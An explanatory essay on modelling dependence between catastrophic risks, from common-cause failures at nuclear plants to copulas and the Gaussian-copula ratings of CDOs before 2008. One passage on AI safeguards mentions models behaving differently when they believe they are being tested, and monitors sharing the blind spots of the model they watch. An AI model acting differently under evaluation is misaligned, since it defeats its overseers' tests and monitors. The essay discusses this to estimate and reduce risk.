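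Lewis and colleagues, whom the Commission had asked to review the study, wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Their example was the failure of three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction. A single rod had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The low model treated the rods as independent, which gives one in a trillion for all three. The high model assumed partial dependence, with all three rods failing in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of the two results is one in a billion. An ordinary average is about 500 times higher, and they saw no more reason to use one than the other. They thought the low model absurd, and would have preferred reasonable bounds to a single number.

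In their review, Lewis and colleagues considered the study's basic method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. But they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty, partly because of how it handled common causes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission disavowed the study's executive summary, and the study regained its standing only after a major reactor accident.

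On 22 March 1975, seven months before the study came out, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a variety of safety systems that were supposed to be independent backups for one another, as Lewis and colleagues recount. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early. After five and a half hours the other four failed too, and the only remaining source of cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The case supports caution about assuming independence, but it also shows that people's ability to improvise can be a safeguard, which the study had not counted. Lewis and colleagues considered that omission a major reason why the study might have overstated the risk.

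The study also tried to calculate how close Browns Ferry had come to disaster. Losing the last four valves earlier would have been more dangerous, because the reactor was boiling off water faster then. The analysts assumed that the valves' failure times followed an exponential distribution with an average of five and a half hours, the only failure time they had observed, and found a 63% chance of an earlier failure. But this method gives 63% whatever the observed time, because the chance that an exponential variable falls below its own average is always 1 − 1/e. Lewis and colleagues objected that the method ignored how the fire had damaged the valves.

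### What AI safeguards have in common

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend several layers of defence against AI risks, so that one can catch what another misses. They also list conditions that can weaken many layers at once, such as a poor safety culture, an underfunded safety team, and competition that leads people to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. All of these can arise when one developer is responsible for every safeguard. A company in a hurry to release a model may shorten its testing, deploy an unfinished monitor, and hire too few reviewers.

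Training data can also be a common cause of failure. Suppose a developer builds a monitor from the same model that the monitor will watch. If neither has learned to recognise a dangerous request in an unusual form, the model will answer it and the monitor will let the answer through. An attacker makes this worse by searching for such requests, whereas a fire at a power plant damages cables without targeting the most important ones.

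Safeguards can also rest on the same untested assumption, for example that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved differently in what they took to be tests than they did elsewhere. Such a model could cause the tests before release, the trials of the monitor and the checks on whether its training had worked to all give misleading results.

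A shared feature is a common cause of failure only if one flaw in it could defeat several safeguards at once. Two safeguards from one company may have little in common if separate teams built them in different ways, and safeguards from different companies may run on the same underlying model.

An estimator who knows how a common cause works should include it explicitly in the risk model. The IAEA reserves the common-cause category for important dependencies whose mechanisms the rest of the model does not represent. Theft of an AI model's weights is a good one to model this way, because it puts the AI model beyond the developer's control, just as publishing the weights does. If theft has a 2% probability and removes all three safeguards, it contributes two percentage points, more than the 1.07% total in the beta-factor example. β then has to cover only the causes not modelled separately.

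### Estimating the common-cause fraction without failure records

Even the nuclear industry has struggled to estimate β. A report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the data as extremely sparse and the choice of method as controversial, and it had to use simulated failures to compare the methods. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes in which every safeguard failed, but they can test their safeguards together.

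Suppose testers make 1,000 varied attempts to obtain dangerous help, and run every attempt against all three safeguards, even when one has already caught it. Each safeguard misses 100 attempts, and 11 get past all three. If the safeguards failed independently, the expected number would be one. Solving the beta-factor formula for 11 in 1,000 gives a β of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 19%. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same three failure rates, but β couldn't be estimated from them.

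Even if none of the 1,000 attempts got past all three safeguards, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, three times the independent figure. A rate of 0.3% corresponds to a β of about 2%. The test also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, more attempts of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

The marginal for misuse requires the probability that the safeguards fail at least once during the period, which depends on the number of real attempts as well as the failure rate per attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

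Audits can find joint failures before anyone exploits them. Lewis and colleagues preferred to estimate the failure rate of reactor shutdown systems from a single discovery, when a test in Germany found a system that did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, implied that the system would be out of order in about 6 of every 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. An AI developer could likewise record every period in which all of its safeguards against some danger were switched off or broken, whether or not anything went wrong. One discovery is weak evidence, but it is direct evidence of joint failure, so the developer does not have to multiply separate failure rates.

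Without such tests or audits, an estimator must rely on judgement and should give a range, as Lewis and colleagues advised. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the probability that all three fail ranges from 0.2% when β is 1% to 3.0% when β is 30%. Even the lower figure is twice the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent.

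## Copulas and tail dependence

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution and specifies all the dependence between them. Unlike a shared-cause model, it describes how strongly two catastrophes tend to happen in the same futures without explaining why. Copulas are widely used in finance and insurance, and before 2008 the Gaussian copula was a standard tool for rating securities backed by pools of loans.

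An estimator might use a copula when she has a marginal for each pathway and a rough idea of how strongly the pathways are related, but no model of why. Copulas suit quantities such as death tolls much better than yes-or-no events.

### From quantities to ranks

Suppose an estimator simulates 1,000 futures and records the deaths from misuse and from misalignment in each. The two sets of death tolls may be distributed very differently, so she replaces each toll with its rank within its own set, divided by 1,000. The 950th-lowest misuse toll, for example, becomes 0.95. If there are no ties, both sets of ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and plotting one against the other shows only how the two tolls are related. Points along the rising diagonal mean that the worst futures for misuse are also the worst for misalignment, while an even scatter means that the two are independent.

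The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks. If U is the rank for misuse and V the rank for misalignment, then

C(u, v) = P(U ≤ u and V ≤ v).

If two quantities are independent, their copula is C(u, v) = uv. If their ranks always match, it is min(u, v), and if their ranks are always opposite, it is max(0, u + v − 1). Every other copula of two quantities lies between the last two, which are the Fréchet limits applied to ranks.

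Abe Sklar proved the central theorem in 1959. Let F(x, y) be the probability that the first quantity is at most x and the second at most y, and let F₁ and F₂ be their separate distributions. Sklar's theorem states that some copula C always satisfies

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)).

If F₁ and F₂ are continuous, only one copula C links them to their joint distribution. Otherwise, Sklar's theorem determines C only at the values that F₁ and F₂ take. Conversely, combining any copula with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution.

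An estimator can therefore revise her distribution of misuse deaths without changing the dependence. Changing the units doesn't affect it either. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, illustrates this with two dice numbered 11 to 16 instead of 1 to 6. The joint distribution of the numbers changes, but the dependence between the dice stays the same.

### Hidden scores and three copulas

A pathway that either leads to catastrophe or does not has no death toll to rank. Modellers get around this by giving each pathway a hidden score, which nobody observes, and saying that the pathway leads to catastrophe when its score passes a threshold. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the thresholds for the running example are 1.75 for misuse (4%), 1.28 for misalignment (10%) and 1.55 for governance failure (6%). The copula of the scores then determines how often they pass their thresholds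 together. With u = 0.96 and v = 0.90 as the chances of escaping misuse and misalignment,

P(A ∪ B) = 1 − C(u, v) and P(A ∩ B) = 1 − u − v + C(u, v).

The **Gaussian copula** takes the scores from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ_ρ is its two-variable version. When ρ is positive, each score can be written as √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E, where M is a normal variable common to all the pathways and each pathway has its own independent E. So this copula is itself a shared-cause model, with a continuous scale of states instead of two.

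This form lets an estimator check whether her choice of ρ matches her beliefs. With ρ = 0.707, an average future (M = 0) carries a 0.06% risk from misuse and a 0.9% risk from misalignment. In a future two standard deviations worse, the risks are 45% and 77%. An estimator who finds that contrast too extreme should choose a lower ρ.

The **Student t copula** starts from the same normal scores and divides all of them by one random positive number. When that number is small, every score moves further from zero, so extreme values tend to occur together. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how much the number varies. As ν grows, the number varies less around 1 and the copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

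The **Gumbel copula** has an explicit formula:

C(u, v) = exp{−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)}, with θ ≥ 1.

Setting θ = 1 gives independence, and larger values give stronger positive dependence. Schmidt warns that copulas of this family take their form mainly because it is mathematically convenient, so a modeller has to check in each case whether they describe anything real.

### Tail dependence

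The three copulas differ most in how they treat extremes. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit of ever more extreme levels:

λ = lim P(V > q | U > q) as q → 1.

| Copula | Coefficient λ | Example with Kendall's tau of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student t | 2 × t_(ν+1)(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]) | 0.40 for ν = 4 |
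| Gumbel | 2 − 2^(1/θ) | 0.59 |

(Here t_(ν+1) is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.)

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation. For two futures drawn at random, it is the probability that the one worse for misuse is also worse for misalignment, minus the probability that it is not. A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree 75% of the time. Tau equals (2/π) × arcsin ρ for the Gaussian and t copulas and 1 − 1/θ for the Gumbel, so the three examples in the table use ρ = 0.707 or θ = 2 to give a tau of 0.5.

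The Gumbel coefficient follows from the formula. When both ranks are at the same level q, C(q, q) is q raised to the power 2^(1/θ). For q = 1 − p with p very small, this is roughly 1 − 2^(1/θ) × p. The probability that both quantities exceed q is 1 − 2q + C(q, q), or roughly (2 − 2^(1/θ)) × p. Dividing by p gives λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ).

The Gaussian copula's tail dependence coefficient is zero because the gap between the first score and the second score's average widens as the first score rises. When the first score is 2.33, a level it exceeds 1% of the time, the second averages 0.707 times that, which is 0.68 lower. When the first is 4.75, a level it exceeds one time in a million, the second averages 1.39 lower. The second score's spread around its average stays the same, so its chance of reaching the first score's level shrinks toward zero.

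Malevergne and Sornette point out in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* that a tail-dependence coefficient of zero does not mean independence. For two one-in-a-million events joined by a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.707, the second occurs in about 4% of the cases where the first does, about 40,000 times as often as if they were independent. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) show in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that the joint probability of two events of probability p shrinks like p^(2/(1+ρ)), apart from a slowly changing factor. Here the exponent is 1.17, much closer to the 1 of tail-dependent events than to the 2 of independent ones.

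The t copula, by contrast, has tail dependence even when its scores are uncorrelated. With ρ = 0 and four degrees of freedom, λ is 0.08, because both scores are divided by the same random number, and a small divisor makes both more extreme.

### The same rank correlation with different tails

A Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.707 and a Gumbel copula with θ = 2 have the same Kendall's tau, so an expert who compared pairs of futures might accept either, but they give quite different results for rare events.

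| Probability of each event | Second given first: Gaussian | Gumbel | Both: Gaussian | Gumbel | At least one: Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 62% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 27% | 59% | 0.27% | 0.59% | 1.73% | 1.41% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 59% | 0.017% | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0.141% |

Each tenfold fall in the probability of the events cuts the chance of the second given the first by about 40% under the Gaussian copula, but hardly changes it under the Gumbel. The Gumbel therefore makes both catastrophes happening 1.3 times as likely as the Gaussian does when each event has a probability of 10%, and 3.5 times as likely when each has a probability of 0.1%. The choice of copula has less effect on the probability of at least one catastrophe, which is about 9% lower under the Gumbel for the 10% events and 23% lower for the 0.1% events.

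The Gumbel formula extends to three pathways by adding a third term inside the square brackets. In the running example, −ln 0.96, −ln 0.90 and −ln 0.94 are 0.0408, 0.1054 and 0.0619, so with θ = 2 the total is

1 − exp{−√(0.0408² + 0.1054² + 0.0619²)} = 12.1%.

| Copula | Total | At least two catastrophes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 18.8% | 1.2% | 0.024% |
| Gaussian, every ρ = 0.707 | 13.7% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
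| Gumbel, θ = 2 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 2.8% |

Most of the fall in the total comes from assuming strong dependence. The choice between the two copulas accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the fall, but it nearly doubles the probability that all three catastrophes occur. For someone who needs only the total, the strength of the dependence therefore matters more than the shape of the tail, at least with marginals of this size.

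The Gumbel copula is also easy to misuse, because it has tail dependence only in the upper tail. If a modeller defines the score so that a low rather than high value means catastrophe, the 62%, 59% and 59% become 39%, 15% and 6%. Kendall's tau is still 0.5, so checking the rank correlation would not reveal the mistake.

### Two yes-or-no events need only one number

If each of two pathways either leads to catastrophe or does not, there are four possible outcomes: both do, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The four probabilities sum to 1, and the two marginals fix two more relations between them, which leaves one number to describe the dependence. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, asks what anyone gains by choosing a copula, which is a whole function, when a single number contains all the information about the dependence.

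The number could be the joint probability or P(B | A). Geenens favours the odds ratio,

ω = P(both) × P(neither) / [P(only A) × P(only B)],

which is 1 under independence. In the two-state governance model, misuse and misalignment both lead to catastrophe in 0.76% of futures, so ω = 0.0076 × 0.8676 / (0.0324 × 0.0924) = 2.2. A misuse catastrophe multiplies the odds of a misalignment catastrophe by 2.2. An estimator who later halves both marginals can keep this ratio, and the joint probability becomes 0.20%, twice what independence would give.

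More than one copula can fit the same two events. Sklar's theorem fixes the copula only at the values that the separate distributions take, and for two yes-or-no events the only informative point is C(0.96, 0.90). Any copula with the right value there fits perfectly. For example, a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.194 and a Gumbel copula with θ = 1.052 both match the governance model's 0.76% probability that both events happen. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence and the Gumbel copula has a tail dependence coefficient of 0.07, but we could not tell which was right from a record of which catastrophes happened, however long.

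Genest and Neslehova (2007), in *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data*, work out how much freedom this leaves. The Kendall's tau of a copula that fits two yes-or-no events can lie anywhere in the range

4 × P(both) × P(neither) − 1 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − 4 × P(only A) × P(only B).

For the governance model, the correlation between the hidden scores could be anywhere from −0.97 to +0.99 without changing how often the two catastrophes coincide.

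One of their examples shows this with two fair coins, each decided by a hidden score. Half the time the two scores have equal ranks, and the other half their ranks are exactly opposite. The coins are independent because they match half the time, even though each score restricts the other to two possible values.

Geenens considers standard copulas unfit for discrete data and argues that naming a particular family is futile when any other family could give the same result. Genest and Neslehova accept that the copula is not unique but still consider copulas a valid way to build joint distributions. Stronger dependence between the scores produces stronger dependence between the events, and copulas are useful for testing how a result changes under different assumptions.

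For a pair of AI pathways, Geenens's argument is stronger. An expert can estimate how likely a misalignment catastrophe is given that a misuse catastrophe occurs, and multiplying her answer by the probability of a misuse catastrophe gives the joint probability. Estimating the correlation between two unobservable scores would be harder for her and have no additional benefit. Genest and Neslehova's argument matters more when there are many pathways.

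### Correlations that no set of futures can produce

Some estimators skip the copula and specify correlations between the events directly. If the probability of catastrophe is 4% from misuse and 10% from misalignment, the correlation between the two events cannot exceed 0.61. Even if every misuse catastrophe comes with a misalignment catastrophe, most misalignment catastrophes still happen without misuse. An estimator who enters 0.8 to represent a strong link implies that both catastrophes happen in 5.1% of futures, which is impossible because misuse catastrophes happen in only 4%.

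A correlation table can also be impossible even when each entry is possible on its own. Suppose she enters the maximum of 0.61 for misuse and misalignment, the maximum of 0.81 for misuse and governance failure, and zero for misalignment and governance failure. The first two entries mean that every misuse catastrophe comes with both of the others. Misalignment and governance failure must therefore occur together in at least 4% of futures, so their correlation must be at least 0.48, not zero.

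Correlations between hidden scores avoid the first problem, since they can take any value from −1 to 1 whatever the marginals, but they do not avoid the second. If misalignment's score has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two scores, those two cannot be uncorrelated with each other. Software usually rejects a correlation table that combines these values, because it would give some combination of the scores a negative variance.

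Anyone who gives a correlation also needs to specify which kind. For misuse and misalignment, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 1.6% if it is between the hidden scores of a Gaussian copula, 2.5% if it is the Kendall's tau of that copula, and 3.3% if it is between the events themselves. An expert who says "about 0.5" could mean any of the three, and the highest joint probability is about twice the lowest.

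### Many pathways

A set of n yes-or-no pathways has 2ⁿ possible combinations of outcomes. Their probabilities must sum to 1 and match n marginals, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 numbers to describe the dependence. That is one number for two pathways, four for three and 1,013 for ten. Nobody can supply 1,013 considered judgements, so the dependence has to be simplified.

A copula is one way to simplify. For ten pathways, a Gaussian copula needs 45 correlations, or only one if every pair has the same correlation. The Gumbel copula needs one value of θ for any number of pathways, but the dependence is then the same for every pair.

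A copula supplies the missing joint probabilities by assumption. With every ρ at 0.707, the Gaussian copula for the running example gives joint probabilities of 2.5% for misuse and misalignment, 1.9% for misuse and governance failure, and 3.4% for misalignment and governance failure. Even if an estimator has good reasons for all three figures, the probability of all three catastrophes could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.9%, and the total anywhere from 12.6% to 14.1%. The Gaussian copula gives 1.5% and 13.7% because of the shape of the normal distribution, not because of any fact about AI.

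A shared-cause model is also a simplification, but experts can discuss its probabilities because nearly every one is the probability of a pathway in a described state of the world. Schmidt argues that modelling the structure of dependence, for example through common factors, is always better than applying an arbitrarily chosen copula. He accepts that a copula can be a "quick fix" when there is no time for a deeper analysis. Schmidt's view seems about right for yes-or-no pathways.

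### When severity matters

Copulas are worth using when the estimator cares how bad each disaster is. Severity is closer to continuous than a yes-or-no outcome, so the copula is closer to unique, and a single conditional probability no longer describes the dependence. Genest and Neslehova expect non-uniqueness to be worst when a quantity takes only a few values.

Simulating severity with a Gaussian copula takes three steps:

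1. Draw a set of correlated normal scores, one for each pathway.
2. Turn each score into a rank between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution function.
3. Read off the death toll at that rank in the pathway's own distribution.

Repeating these steps many thousands of times gives a joint distribution of death tolls. Other copulas work the same way, except that the first two steps must produce ranks with a different dependence. The method also applies to Perrier's delivery business, which has separate distributions for costs and delays.

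The choice of copula now affects the total in a new way. Suppose misuse and misalignment each have a 10% chance of killing at least 5% of humanity and a 1% chance of killing at least 10%. A catastrophe means at least 10% dead, which happens if either disaster reaches 10% or if both reach 5%. (This simple rule ignores pairs such as 7% and 4%.) The probability of a catastrophe is then

2 × 1% + P(both reach 5%) − 2 × P(misuse reaches 10% and misalignment reaches 5%).

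The subtraction removes futures that the first two terms count twice, and the 2 in front of it accounts for the fact that misuse and misalignment can swap roles. The result is 2.8% if the death tolls are independent, 5.2% with the Gaussian copula, 6.2% with the Gumbel, and 10% if the two ranks always agree.

As before, dependence raises the total when lesser disasters add up, and tail dependence raises it further. The copula also describes the dependence with a single parameter. Three levels of severity for each pathway (below 5%, from 5% to 10%, and above 10%) give nine combinations, and describing the dependence between them directly takes four numbers beyond the marginals. Finer levels would take many more, but the copula would still need only one.

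Adding up many small harms can strengthen dependence too. Correlations too weak to notice between individual losses can produce a strong correlation between their sums, and Cooke, Kousky and Joe find that under certain circumstances this also amplifies tail dependence. Suppose the harm from each of two pathways is the sum of losses in 100 places, all equally variable, and any two losses have a correlation of only 0.02, whether they come from the same pathway or not. The correlation between the two sums is

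100 × 0.02 / (1 + 99 × 0.02) = 0.67.

An estimator who looked only at individual losses would probably have treated the pathways as independent.

### Choosing a copula without data

Even with plenty of data, the right copula can be hard to identify. Malevergne and Sornette tested the Gaussian copula on pairs of currencies, metals and large American stocks. They rejected it for the metals but not for most of the currency and stock pairs. Where they could not reject the Gaussian, they could not reject a t copula with enough degrees of freedom either. They calculated that for highly correlated pairs, the tail dependence the Gaussian leaves out could be as large as 0.6. A copula can therefore pass a statistical test and still be badly wrong about joint extremes, because few of the observations tested are extreme.

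A later study with far more data, *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies* (Münnix and Schäfer, 2011), averaged the copulas of all pairs among 428 stocks in the S&P 500 index of large American companies from 2007 to 2010. Large moves coincided more often than Gaussian copulas with the same correlations implied, especially between October 2008 and April 2009, during the financial crisis. Over four-hour periods, the Gaussian copula fit the data fairly well away from the extremes, so data from ordinary days would have been of little use for predicting how the stocks behaved in a crash.

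For AI catastrophes there are no joint extremes to examine, only near misses and smaller incidents. A dataset of minor AI incidents might show how misuse and misalignment are related at low severity, but extending that relation to catastrophes requires an assumption about the tail. In *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, written for actuaries, Staudt (2010) calls the use of copulas as much art as science and argues that concern about extreme events should guide the choice of copula as much as statistical fit.

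If some condition could make every AI pathway dangerous at once, such as a war that ends both safety testing and international agreements, a copula with tail dependence is the more natural choice. If each pathway's worst outcomes have mostly separate causes, the Gaussian copula may be adequate. An estimator who cannot decide can run the calculation with both. In the severity example, the two copulas gave 5.2% and 6.2%, a smaller difference than most estimators' uncertainty about the marginals. For two events of probability 0.1%, however, the joint probabilities differed by a factor of 3.5, so reporting only one would conceal the effect of the most important assumption, the choice of copula.

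## What went wrong with correlation in the CDO ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds. They used Gaussian copulas to estimate how likely it was that many loans would default together. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) counts 727 CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007 whose pools consisted mainly of mortgage securities and similar assets. It puts the eventual write-downs at $420 billion, on an original value of $641 billion.

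To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely each asset in the pool was to default and how the defaults were related, and the agencies got both estimates wrong. An estimate of total AI risk needs the same two inputs, the marginal probability of each pathway and the dependence between pathways.

### Pooling and tranching

A CDO's claims, called tranches, absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds. Each bond promises $1 and has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two tranches that also promise $1 each. The junior tranche absorbs the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default.

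| Correlation between the two defaults | Junior tranche fails | Senior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the pool's expected loss, so the two chances of failure add up to 20% in every row.

With three independent bonds divided into three tranches, the tranches have a 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% chance of failing. Two thirds of the money is in tranches safer than the bonds. This made CDOs profitable, because many investors could buy only highly rated securities, and a bank could turn mediocre bonds into tranches that qualified.

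The same method works on the junior tranches. A junior tranche from the two-bond pool fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools it with an identical tranche from two other bonds, and all four bonds are independent, a senior claim on the new pool fails only 3.6% of the time. A CDO built from other CDOs' tranches is called a CDO-squared.

"The Formula That Killed Wall Street" (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) shows how correlation affects losses in a large pool of loans that each have a 2% chance of default. With a correlation of 0.01, losses stay close to 2% of the pool. With a correlation of 0.99, the pool usually loses almost nothing but occasionally loses nearly everything. The average loss is 2% in both cases, so an analyst who checks only the average cannot tell the two pools apart.

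### Raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it the same way.

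They set the correlation within each pool at 0.20, assigned ratings, and then raised the correlation. Ratings run from AAA at the top to C near the bottom, and BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating.

| Tranche | Rating at 0.20 | Rating at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| CDO, junior | Below the scale | C |
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB− | B range |
| CDO, senior | AAA | BBB range |
| CDO-squared, junior | C | Below the scale |
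| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA |

Higher correlation within the pools made the junior tranche of the ordinary CDO safer and the other two tranches riskier, as in the two-bond example. In the CDO-squared, even the junior tranche got worse, and the mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to C and lost 25% of its expected payoff. The assets of the CDO-squared were the mezzanine tranches of the original pools, which had become more likely to fail. A change in dependence at the lower level therefore changed the marginal probabilities at the upper level. The senior tranche of the CDO-squared kept its AAA rating largely because Coval and colleagues modeled the 40 pools as unrelated to one another.

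Errors in the default probability were as damaging as errors in the correlation. When Coval and colleagues raised the default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff.

(The 0.20 is not comparable with the correlations that rating agencies used. In a Gaussian copula whose hidden scores had a correlation of 0.20, no bond at all would default in about 15% of cases. Coval and colleagues' results imply 2.5%, which fits a score correlation of 0.04, the square of 0.20. On that scale, they raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.36.)

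### Where the figure of 0.3 came from

*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) uses documents and 87 interviews to reconstruct how the agencies chose their correlations. The CDOs that did the most damage had two layers, like the CDO-squared in the simulation. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages into mortgage-backed securities and divided these into tranches. CDOs then bought those tranches, often ones rated only BBB, and issued new tranches that were mostly rated AAA.

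In November 2001, Standard & Poor's released rating software based on a Gaussian copula. The agency set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3, partly because this gave ratings similar to those from its previous method. It also tried to estimate a correlation for mortgage securities, but one of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that too few had ever defaulted to give a reliable answer. Standard & Poor's also used 0.3 for two mortgage securities backed by the same type of loan.

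Moody's reached a similar figure from its own history of upgrades and downgrades, with some added judgement. Fitch seems to have used 0.55 for securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). But Fitch ran its model one year at a time, which produced fewer cases of mass default than a single run over the whole period, so its higher figure may not have made its ratings stricter.

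A correlation of 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One estimate, based on losses in pairs of American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002, was 0.06. Critics of Standard & Poor's correlations objected to its assumption that companies in different industries were unrelated, and MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw the trouble that 0.3 would cause. According to one interviewee, using 0.5 instead would have made CDOs of BBB-rated mortgage tranches unprofitable to create.

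The estimate of 0.06 was low because house prices rose almost continuously in the years it covered. Most of the losses came from local problems that were largely unrelated. Similarly, in the two-state model of AI governance, someone who observed only futures with strong governance would find no dependence between the pathways, because the dependence comes entirely from the possibility that governance is weak.

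### Credit for diversification, taken twice

In each agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When CDOs began to buy mortgage securities, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as inputs and analysed the pool much as it would a pool of company bonds.

This was a mistake because the two kinds of asset carry different risks. A company can fail for reasons of its own, such as a bad product, and pooling many companies' bonds dilutes such risks. A mortgage-backed security is already a pool of mortgages. Its issuer had usually spread them across the country, and the first group had given the security a better rating for that. Most of the remaining risk was that house prices would fall everywhere, and combining many such securities did little to reduce it. According to MacKenzie, the agencies often counted the benefit of diversification twice.

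Suppose a nationwide fall in house prices has a 2% probability, and it is the only thing that would make the BBB tranches of diversified mortgage securities fail. There is then a 2% chance that all these tranches fail together. An analyst who knew only that each tranche has a 2% chance of failure, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that two given tranches both fail at 0.04%.

Different CDOs were also exposed to the same bonds, so one bond's failure could hit several CDOs at once. Cordell and colleagues trace how $64 billion of BBB-rated subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets, largely because contracts that copied a bond's payments let many CDOs take on its risk.

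Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one rating agency estimated the correlation between BBB tranches out of curiosity. They modelled the mortgages themselves rather than starting from the ratings of the mortgage securities. They then distributed the losses among the securities, counted how often BBB tranches failed together, and found a correlation of about 0.8. But their method was crude and they weren't responsible for rating these CDOs at the time, so they never wrote up the result.

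The agencies did better when the same group rated both the CDOs and the securities built from them. Their CDO groups rated both corporate CDOs and the CDO-squareds built from those, and they rated a CDO-squared by merging the underlying companies into one pool. They therefore gave credit for diversification only once, and noticed when the same company appeared in several of the underlying CDOs. This made CDO-squareds less profitable to create, and their market stayed comparatively small.

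### Weighing the explanations

*'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) concludes that it would be unreasonable to blame the Gaussian copula in itself, though that is the best-known explanation, because the formula's effects depended on how organisations used it. Its lack of tail dependence is a real weakness in a model of mass default, but the specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 were using the oldest and simplest Gaussian copula in finance. The agencies could have used the formula to detect the danger if they had applied it to mortgages instead of to securities that another group had already rated. The investment bankers who used it every day on corporate CDOs also lost money in the crisis, but not enough to make their banks fail.

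The default probabilities were a bigger problem. MacKenzie compares Standard & Poor's assumptions with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Underestimating the correlation could explain part of this gap, because strongly related securities mostly survive or fail together, but it cannot easily explain all of it. If each BBB security really had a 0.488% chance of default, a default rate of 56% or more could occur at most 0.87% of the time, however the defaults were related, because a higher frequency would push the average above 0.488%. Given how far lending standards had fallen, underestimated default probabilities are a much more plausible explanation than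 an event with less than a 1% chance.

Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, also studied 735 CDOs and traced their poor performance mainly to low-quality housing assets from 2006 and 2007. Cordell and colleagues report that in early 2007 analysts expected losses of 3% to 5% on subprime mortgages. Losses of about 8% would have wiped out the BBB tranches and the CDOs that had bought little else. A moderate error in the expected loss was enough to destroy these CDOs only because their assets would all fail at about the same level of mortgage losses.

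Some traders got the default probabilities right and still lost heavily. MacKenzie describes a group at Morgan Stanley that doubted the American mortgage market and had bet $2 billion against BBB-rated tranches. The group also took on the risk of other banks' safest CDO tranches and lost $9 billion. They expected many mortgage securities to fail, but not enough at once for the losses to reach those tranches.

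The agencies also had reasons to be lenient, since issuers paid for the ratings and could choose which agency to hire. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the AAA share of 916 CDOs with the share that the rating agency's own model supported. The agency made the AAA share larger than its model supported in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added an average of 12.1% of the CDO's value to the AAA tranche. The agency made these adjustments after running the model, so the model's errors cannot explain them. CDOs with larger adjustments performed worse afterwards. Griffin and Tang calculate that if the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB.

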